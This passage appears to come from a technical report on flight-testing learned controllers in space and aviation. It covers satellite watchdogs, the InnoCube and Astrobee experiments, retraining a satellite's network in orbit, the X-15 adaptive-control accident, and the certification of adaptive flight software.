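The satellite's attitude in flight was usually within 5 degrees of its attitude in the simple simulations, processor tests and hardware tests. The largest differences came as it settled after big turns. A difference of 5 degrees matters near a limit, because a turn that comes within 48 degrees of the Sun in simulation could come within 43 degrees in orbit.

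The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. They explain that nobody can know those conditions days or weeks in advance with enough precision, so tests before a flight can show only trends and likely limits. The comparison is good evidence that the simulators reproduce the satellite's motion, but it is not a successful forecast. For a stricter test, engineers could simulate the flight from many possible starting conditions, record the range of results before launch and check whether the actual flight falls inside it.

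### BetterNet's warning

BetterNet, the watchdog on this satellite, estimates how likely the network is to meet its requirements. Each node in the network produces a number, called an activation, whenever the network runs. In medium-fidelity simulations, the team recorded the hidden layers' activations and the network's performance, then fitted a statistical model relating the two.

Suppose one node usually gives a high value when the Sun is near the target. In simulation, the network might meet both requirements in 95 percent of cases where the value is low, but only 40 percent where it is high. If the value rises in flight, BetterNet's predicted chance of success falls. The real model can combine many activations, so it may detect patterns that no engineer specified.

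BetterNet also calculates an outlier score, which measures how much the current situation differs from the simulations used to fit the model. A low prediction with a low outlier score means the network is in a familiar situation where it often performs badly. If the outlier score is high, even a high prediction is not very reliable.

In the flight data, BetterNet's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the satellite lost the target. That is plenty of time to switch to another controller. The outlier score stayed low, so the simulations had covered similar cases. To use the prediction as an alarm, engineers still have to choose the level at which to act. A single event also can't show how often the prediction would fall without a failure following, or how many failures would occur without warning.

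A simpler program might have given the same warning. Hobbs and colleagues define the target in a frame that turns with the satellite around the Earth, so the Sun appears to circle once per orbit, moving up to about 22 degrees in 350 seconds. Ordinary code could use the orbit to predict when the Sun would come within 15 degrees of the target. BetterNet would be more valuable if it could predict failures that this calculation misses, such as the network giving up a target it could have kept.

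#### Whether the ECSS advice applies

The reasons for the ECSS advice against guarding machine learning with more machine learning also apply to BetterNet, although it is a statistical model rather than a second neural network controller. A simulator error that trains the network to turn too late could also make BetterNet predict that late turns usually succeed. BetterNet also depends on the network's activations, so it could miss a danger that doesn't affect them.

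BetterNet therefore makes most sense as an early warning, with a conventional guardrail enforcing the 45-degree limit even if BetterNet fails to give a warning. A false alarm might still interrupt the mission.

### Würzburg's control of the wheels

Djebko and colleagues gave their network more direct control on InnoCube. It set the torque of three reaction wheels once a second, with no conventional controller in between.

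Their safety cage, based on the ECSS handbook, limited how fast the wheels could spin and accelerate. The wheel limits matter because speeding up a wheel turns the satellite in the opposite direction:

satellite's rate of turn = wheel inertia × wheel speed / satellite inertia

Wheel speed was limited to 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the long axis, around which the satellite turns more easily. If the satellite and wheels start at rest, a wheel at its limit turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second on the first two axes and about 24 on the long axis. The team considered 20 degrees per second dangerous, so a separate monitor also checked the turning rate. If the satellite exceeded a limit, the monitor would switch off the network and leave the satellite idle. This was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and can generate power while tumbling.

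The network first controlled the satellite on 30 October 2025, during a ground contact. It took 114 seconds to bring all three axes within 1 degree of the target and keep them there. The team then trained it further, with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, and tested the new version in December. In 13 turns across two sets of experiments, the new version settled within 1 degree every time, and the safety cage never had to intervene.

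The satellite's standard controller settled within 1 degree in only 5 of 13 similar turns. But its strictest accuracy requirement was 17 degrees, and nobody retuned it for the comparison, so this result does not show that learned controllers are better. The measurements also came only from gyroscopes, which can drift. If the gyroscopes had an uncorrected error of 0.01 degrees per second, the satellite could turn 9 degrees in 15 minutes while its data still showed it on target.

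The flight was a good test of how the network handled hardware problems that the team had not included in the simulation. After power-up, the wheels sometimes ignored commands for up to 20 seconds, and they were unreliable at low speeds. The network still reached the target, but it averaged 66 seconds over the seven repeated turns, compared with 34 in simulation. Hobbs and colleagues found a closer match to simulation, perhaps partly because their conventional control board handled the wheels.

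### Learned control on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. In 2025, two teams tested learned software on it and gave that software very different amounts of authority.

#### Direct control of the fans

On 27 May, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced Astrobee's standard motion controller with a small neural network. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* that the network commanded force and torque in every direction of motion. Conventional software turned these commands into fan thrust.

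The team had trained the network on 10,000 simulated robots at once. They used a curriculum of 22 levels, starting with one fixed destination half a metre away and gradually varying the destination, orientation and mass. The reward for position was proportional to:

1 − tanh(error / threshold)

With a threshold of 0.1 metres, the reward is about 0.8 at an error of 2 centimetres but 0.0001 at half a metre. A robot that starts far away therefore gets almost no reward for moving a little closer, which may be why starting with an easy task helped so much. In simulation, Stewart and colleagues found that the network trained with the curriculum reached its goal in 92 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for one trained without it.

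An 8 percent failure rate in simulation would be alarming for a docking spacecraft, but Astrobee had a standard controller to fall back on. In flight, the robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, and its first attempt to dock failed. Astrobee's error check found that its position was too far off and automatically returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot still. Chapin and colleagues suspect a problem with Astrobee's estimate of its own position, but could not determine the cause. An operator then started a second attempt, and the network docked the robot even though the ground had lost contact.

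This is stronger evidence for a fallback than the other flights provide, because here the fallback was needed. The case for replacing the standard controller is weaker. The network met the required tolerances of 10 centimetres and 20 degrees in the manoeuvres that succeeded, but was less precise than the standard controller. It also did no better than the standard controller in simulation when the team removed 7 of the robot's 9 kilograms to test whether the network could adapt.

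#### Suggestions for a conventional planner

On 13 February, a Stanford team used a network only to suggest paths for a robot. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes how a conventional solver improved each suggestion step by step until it met the limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. The solver usually starts from a straight line instead. Operators on the ground could also take over if the robot lost track of its position.

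The team planned the same problems with and without the network's suggestions. For paths that involved rotation, the suggestions cut the average number of solver steps from 634 to 254 and the running time from 2.6 to 1.1 seconds. For virtual obstacles like those in the training data, they halved the number of steps. For simple straight movements and unfamiliar obstacles, they slightly increased the solver's work on average.

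Some paths the network suggested around unfamiliar obstacles went straight through them, but the solver corrected these paths before the robot moved. The network's mistakes therefore caused delays but did not make the robot's motion unsafe. This arrangement works when engineers can write down a function's limits and the solver has enough time to finish.

### The Shield AI and Sedaro test

In August 2026, the defence company Shield AI announced a test of its autonomy software, Hivemind, on a satellite owned by NOVI Space. Only the companies have reported the results. According to Shield AI (2026), Hivemind balanced imaging tasks, pointing, battery charge and satellite health across a group of six satellites. Five of the six were virtual, so the test provides little evidence about coordinating real satellites with failed radios or worn batteries.

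Software from Sedaro, a simulation company, had to approve each of Hivemind's commands. Sedaro's chief executive says that the company's onboard models let operators check decisions before the satellite carries them out. Over 24 hours, the satellite executed 189 approved commands, or about one every eight minutes.

The number of commands that Sedaro's software rejected would be more informative, but Shield AI doesn't report it. A count of zero could mean that Hivemind performed well or that the checks were too lenient. Shield AI also doesn't say whether this version of Hivemind contained a trained neural network. It reports an 8-percentage-point increase in how often the satellite initiated contact through the Iridium network, but attributes this to a second experiment with Sedaro's software.

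### What these flights establish

| Test | Authority | Fallback or check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Where to point | Watchdog and guardrails, apparently only in shadow mode | Avoided the Sun but lost the target |
| Djebko and colleagues | Wheel torque | Fixed limits and automatic shutdown | 13 of 13 turns settled within 1 degree |
| Chapin and colleagues | Force and torque | Automatic return to the standard controller | 7 of 8 manoeuvres succeeded |
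| Banerjee and colleagues | Suggested paths only | Conventional solver, operator takeover | 50 to 60 percent fewer steps on some familiar problems |
| Shield AI | Imaging, pointing and power | Approval by Sedaro's software | 189 commands executed, by the company's count |

Together, the flights show that engineers can train a small network in simulation, run it on modest flight hardware and use it to control a real vehicle without further training in space. This was uncertain before 2025. Djebko and colleagues describe an earlier attempt on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite in which the learned controller never got full control in orbit. Its developers tested full control only in simulation and on the ground.

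The flights give very little information about failure rates. By the failure-free test formula, one successful orbit shows with 95 percent confidence only that the probability of failure is below 95 percent. The 13 turns on InnoCube lower that limit to about 21 percent if they count as independent tests, but that assumption is generous because most of the tests in one set repeated the same turn. All the vehicles could also usually recover from a mistake in the jobs they were given, unlike a lander near the ground.

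Running a network without giving it control is a cheaper way to gather more cases. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, did this on a CubeSat. Their network used information about the satellite to choose whether to drift, charge the battery or slow the reaction wheels, but the satellite did not carry out its choices. Operators could compare those choices with what the satellite did. The method is safe, but it can't reveal problems that develop when one command affects the next, such as the overly frequent waypoints that Hobbs and colleagues found. Whitney and Melville therefore plan to have operators approve each action individually, then approve certain types of action in advance and let the network choose when to use them.

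## Approving models that change after launch

Most of the networks on these flights kept the same weights throughout, but a long mission gives engineers reasons to change them. Cameras age, wheels wear, and the first images from orbit may differ from the training data. Which of the earlier evidence still applies after a change depends on where the network is retrained and whether anyone can test it before it takes control.

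| How the model changes | What someone can approve | What changes afterwards | Earlier evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers train and test new weights on the ground, then upload them | The exact weights that will fly | Nothing until the next upload | Tests of timing, memory, interfaces and separate safeguards |
| The spacecraft trains new weights and checks them before use | The training program, its data and the check | The weights, perhaps before anyone on the ground has tested them | The same, if training doesn't disturb other software |
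| The model keeps learning while it controls the vehicle | The learning rule, its limits and the fallback | The weights, during every manoeuvre | Tests of the fallback, and any proof whose assumptions stay true |

In all three cases, tests of how the old weights behaved say little about the new ones.

### New weights from the ground

InnoCube's controller is an example of ground retraining. When the Würzburg team flew its retrained network, the wheels, computer and safety cage stayed the same, so the team could reuse its evidence about them.

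A new version must also still meet the requirements that have not changed. ECSS calls the ability to improve a system in this way maintainability. Engineers can check it by repeating all the earlier tests, which they have time to do on the ground.

The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, shows how quickly a team can revise a learned controller when something else protects the vehicle. Teams in a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, trained software agents for air combat in simulation, flew them, and revised the software on the ground between flights. DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, though that figure doesn't show how much the agents changed.

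The agents first flew against simulated opponents, and the testers found some differences from the simulation results. In September 2023 an agent flew against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the agent off, and DARPA says they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had automatic limits that could return control to its ordinary flight system.

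The pilots and the automatic limits did not depend on which version of the agent was flying, so revising it did not weaken the protection they provided. But a pilot can't always intervene in time. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft were about 1.1 seconds apart at 2,000 feet, so safety also depended on keeping them off a collision course.

### Training on board the spacecraft

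Two European missions trained models in orbit before 2025. ESA's OPS-SAT, launched in 2019, retrained a fault-detection model with live flight data. D-Orbit's ION carrier, launched in January 2022, trained a cloud detector on a Myriad X chip. In 2025, Lupu and colleagues went further and steered a satellite with a model trained in orbit.

Their network marked the Moon in thermal images. The team chose 40 images from orbit, including different phases of the Moon and some overexposed shots, and labelled them on the ground. The labels took up 172 KB, compared with 6.5 MB for the network's weights. At 9,600 bits per second, sending the labels would take about two and a half minutes, compared with an hour and a half for new weights.

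On 8 August 2025, the satellite's Jetson computer trained the network for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images. It then restarted from the saved weights and trained for another 30. The 60 epochs took about 13 minutes, and the overlap score rose above 0.9. The team trained the network again on 15 December.

The score is encouraging, but the sample was tiny. The team used 75 percent of the images for training, 5 percent (two images) for validation and 20 percent (eight images) for testing. The score is also an average over the classes in the image. If one class is the background, as in the team's ground tests, scores of 0.99 for the background and 0.82 for the Moon would average above 0.9.

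Lupu and colleagues report no pass mark that new weights had to reach before use. They had time to examine the results, because the August weights first steered the satellite in November and the December weights in January. The satellite could also tolerate a bad result, so operators could accept the experiment without first showing that the new weights were reliable. It had no thrusters, its antennas worked in almost any direction, and operators usually powered the experiment computer for less than an hour at a time. The main flight computer kept a read-only copy of its basic software and started from that copy after every reset.

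#### Why the tracking failed and then worked

To follow the Moon, the satellite calculated the centre of the area the network had marked. A Kalman filter smoothed this position, and the attitude controller turned the satellite to bring the Moon to the centre of the image. The first attempt, on 25 November, ended when the code crashed. The table shows the later attempts, with the average error over the first three minutes and the error at the end of them. The images were 640 pixels wide.

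| Date | Main change from the previous run | Average error, pixels | Final error, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Second attempt, in which the Kalman filter diverged | 168 | 197 |
| 6 January | New weights | 200 | 188 |
| 9 January | Camera buffer cut from four images to one | 580 | 2,357 |
| 10 January | Two images a second instead of one, gain cut from 2 to 1, extra smoothing | 177 | 37 |
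| 26 January | Gain cut to 0.5, extra smoothing removed | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 30 January | None | 13.5 | 1.2 |

All five January runs used the weights from December, so retraining cannot explain the improvement between them. The main fixes were to the delay and the gain, the size of the correction for a given error. The team had set the gain to 2 by mistake, so when the Moon was 10 pixels left of centre, the satellite's correction was 20 pixels. With four images in the buffer at one image a second, the satellite was also reacting to a view several seconds old.

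A simple calculation shows why that combination fails. Suppose each correction uses the error from one step earlier:

new error = current error − gain × previous error

| Gain | Successive errors, starting at 10 pixels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10, 10, −10, −30, −10, 50, 70 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 |
| 0.5 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 |

At a gain of 2 the swings grow, at 1 they continue forever, and at 0.5 they die away. The extra smoothing on 10 January probably made the swings worse, because averaging the commands over four seconds added more delay.

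The team often changed several settings at once, so the runs don't show how much each one helped. The errors measure the distance from the image centre to the position calculated by the satellite's own software, so they could have been small even if the network had consistently marked the wrong place. Lupu and colleagues attribute the remaining small swings to noise in the network's outline of the Moon.

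### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

Lupu and colleagues froze the weights before the satellite used them to steer. Most experience with controllers that keep changing while in use comes from aircraft, and it includes a fatal accident.

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. The third one had a controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain but contained no neural network. In the thin air at the top of a flight, the control surfaces have to move a long way to have any effect, but in dense air the same movement can overload the aircraft. The MH-96 therefore kept changing the gain to keep it close to the highest value the aircraft could take without oscillating.

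*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight of 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. After 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and the pilot, Michael Adams, was killed.

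The loads from that oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but the MH-96 did not start the accident. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not consider it critical to the flight. Flight controllers saw erratic data and still told Adams that he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have recovered if the controllers had aborted it. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. He was supposed to, but he was extremely busy by then.

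Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. This was the aircraft's 65th flight, and by the failure-free test formula, 64 flights without such a loss show only that the probability of one is below about 4.6 percent per flight. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only accident to kill crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. The adaptive control for NASA's Space Launch System rocket still borrows concepts from the X-15, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

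### Neural networks that learned on an F-15

NASA later flew neural networks whose weights changed during flight, on a modified F-15. The aim was to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe a conventional controller that compared the aircraft's motion with a model of how it should respond. The network added its own correction, a weighted sum of inputs such as sensor readings and pilot commands. Each weight changed according to this rule:

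rate of change = −G × (Z × input + L × |Z| × weight)

*Z* is a signal based on the tracking error, *G* sets the speed of learning, and *L* restrains the growth of the weights. Suppose the input is 1, *Z* stays at 0.1 because of a faulty sensor, and *G* is 2. Without the *L* term, the weight would fall by 0.2 every second indefinitely. If *L* is 0.5, the weight stops at −2, because the two terms in the bracket then cancel. The restraint also prevents the weight from reaching −3, even if that is the right value. Bosworth lists two further restraints: fixed limits on the weights and a dead zone in which small errors cause no learning.

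Nobody could approve the weights in advance, so the project tested the learning rule, the limits and the return to conventional control. The network ran on a single computer with no backup, and the engineers worried most that it might suddenly command an extreme movement of a control surface. Their first monitor switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded a set limit. In simulation the monitor acted at 6 g, but the aircraft still reached about 10.5 g because of its momentum. In a similar test of the roll axis, the monitor did not act because the sideways acceleration never reached its limit. The engineers added a second monitor, a floating limiter, which held the peak to about 2.3 g.

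*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes flights in 2006 in which the network learned in real time while the flight control system simulated failures. With one tail surface locked in place, learning generally improved the aircraft's pitch response but caused a tendency to oscillate in roll. In another test, engineers made the aircraft less stable, and learning restored some of the lost stability.

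### What a stability proof covers

Larson and colleagues also had a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. Such proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that acts like stored energy. If this quantity never increases, the errors that make it up can't grow without limit.

Take an aircraft with one weight. Let *e* be the tracking error in degrees and *w* the distance between the weight and its ideal value:

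rate of change of e = −e + w

rate of change of w = −G × e

The Lyapunov function is:

V = e²/2 + w²/(2G)

The rate of change of *V* is e(−e + w) + (w/G)(−Ge). The terms containing *w* cancel and leave −e², which is never above zero, so *V* never increases. If *e* starts at 2 degrees, *w* starts at 3 and *G* is 4, then *V* starts at 3.125, so the error can never exceed 2.5 degrees during learning.

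A bounded error can still be unsafe. If *w* starts at 30 instead, the same proof allows an error of up to 15 degrees, which could be enough to lose the aircraft. Faster learning tightens the bound, and raising *G* to 400 brings it back to 2.5 degrees.

The proof also assumes that an ideal weight exists and stays constant, which may not be true while damage is spreading. The control surfaces must move as commanded, without reaching a limit. No outside disturbance can be present, because a steady gust can keep pushing the weights away from their ideal values. The learning rule must also receive the error immediately. In this example, the aircraft stays stable with a delay of up to about a quarter of a second when *G* is 4, but a delay of 2.5 milliseconds is enough to make it unstable when *G* is 400, so the fast learning that improved the bound would fail on most real hardware.

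Engineers usually protect ordinary controllers against such surprises with gain and phase margins, which measure how much extra gain or delay a system can take before it becomes unstable. In the example, these margins are easy to calculate because the network's input is constant. Real inputs change with the aircraft's motion, and Dydek (2007), in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, explains that the margins do not generally apply to adaptive controllers.

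The X-15's controller shows that a design can be stable in theory but fail to tolerate real conditions. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blamed the crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes a replacement design, based on a Lyapunov proof, that allows for control surfaces reaching the ends of their travel. This removes one doubtful assumption, but the X-15's surfaces also reached a separate limit on how fast they could move.

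### Why adaptive software has no route to certification

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that five decades of research had not yet put a controller that learns in flight on a commercial aircraft. Manufacturers had used only a simpler method, in which the software picks gains that engineers worked out beforehand for each flight condition. Jacklin blamed the certification process for the absence of learning controllers.

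NASA commissioned a study of the problem from Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) sorts adaptive and intelligent algorithms by type and looks for gaps in certification for each. The basic obstacle is that civil aviation expects engineers to specify and verify a system's correct behaviour completely before it operates, but an adaptive controller is useful when something happens that its designers did not specify.

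In *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues checked an example adaptive controller against every objective in DO-178C. They concluded that deciding which objectives suit adaptive systems in general is extremely difficult, but that it can be done for a particular system. They also proposed additional objectives for the aircraft system as a whole. These system-level objectives are probably more promising, because engineers can state how far an aircraft may stray from its path even when they can't predict the controller's weights. They have not yet led to a standard, and the first version of ARP6983/ED-324 will cover only frozen models.

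### Controls on updates, and what each one misses

Without such a standard, a project that wants to update a model has to combine several partial protections.

A project can limit how far the weights may move, as NASA did on the F-15. The limit should be measured from the approved version, because if each update may change a weight by 1 percent of its latest value, 70 updates can double it. Even a tight limit doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because a small change in one number can break a rule. For example, rounding broke the Sun-avoiding network's rule by moving its limit from 45 to 44.9 degrees.

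The spacecraft can also test new weights on stored data before it uses them. Those data may be out of date, since models are often retrained because conditions have changed, and fresh images have no labels until someone adds them. If the spacecraft keeps testing new versions, an unsafe one may eventually pass by luck. A test can also miss problems that lie outside the weights. On Lupu and colleagues' flights, a test on stored Moon images would have given the same result before the failed runs in early January as before the successful ones, because the weights were identical.

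A trial run without authority, or shadow mode, can expose bad decisions under current conditions, but it would have missed the oscillations caused by Lupu and colleagues' gain setting. It also suits a continuous learner badly, because the learner keeps adjusting to errors it detects but can't correct. Under the simple rule in the stability example, with *G* at 4 and a steady error of 0.1 degrees, the weight would drift by 24 in a minute.

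If an update goes wrong, the spacecraft can return to a saved version. Lupu and colleagues kept a copy of the experiment computer's files from launch for this purpose. But something has to detect the problem first, and restoring old weights can't recover spent fuel or undo a collision. The F-15 simulation showed that a lot can happen even after a prompt switch. The saved version may also be wrong for a vehicle that has changed since launch.

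Runtime assurance can limit the harm from any version of the model, as long as the safeguard's assumptions about the vehicle remain accurate. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, explains that the Simplex architecture is difficult to apply to a damaged aircraft because its certified backup is designed for an undamaged one. The protection would have to be removed when the damage occurs, and Rushby considers it impossible to certify an automatic switch that does this. The same problem could arise on a spacecraft if one of its three reaction wheels failed, because a safeguard that assumes all three work might order a turn that two can't complete. A safeguard also has little to check an updated image network's output against.

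These protections work best in combination and when the spacecraft has time to wait. A satellite that can wait after training can test its new weights, run them for a week without giving them control, and get approval from the ground before using them. A controller that learns during a manoeuvre can't wait, so it has to rely on limits, a fallback and runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues leave continuous learning in orbit outside their test framework and say that verifying it will need additional techniques.
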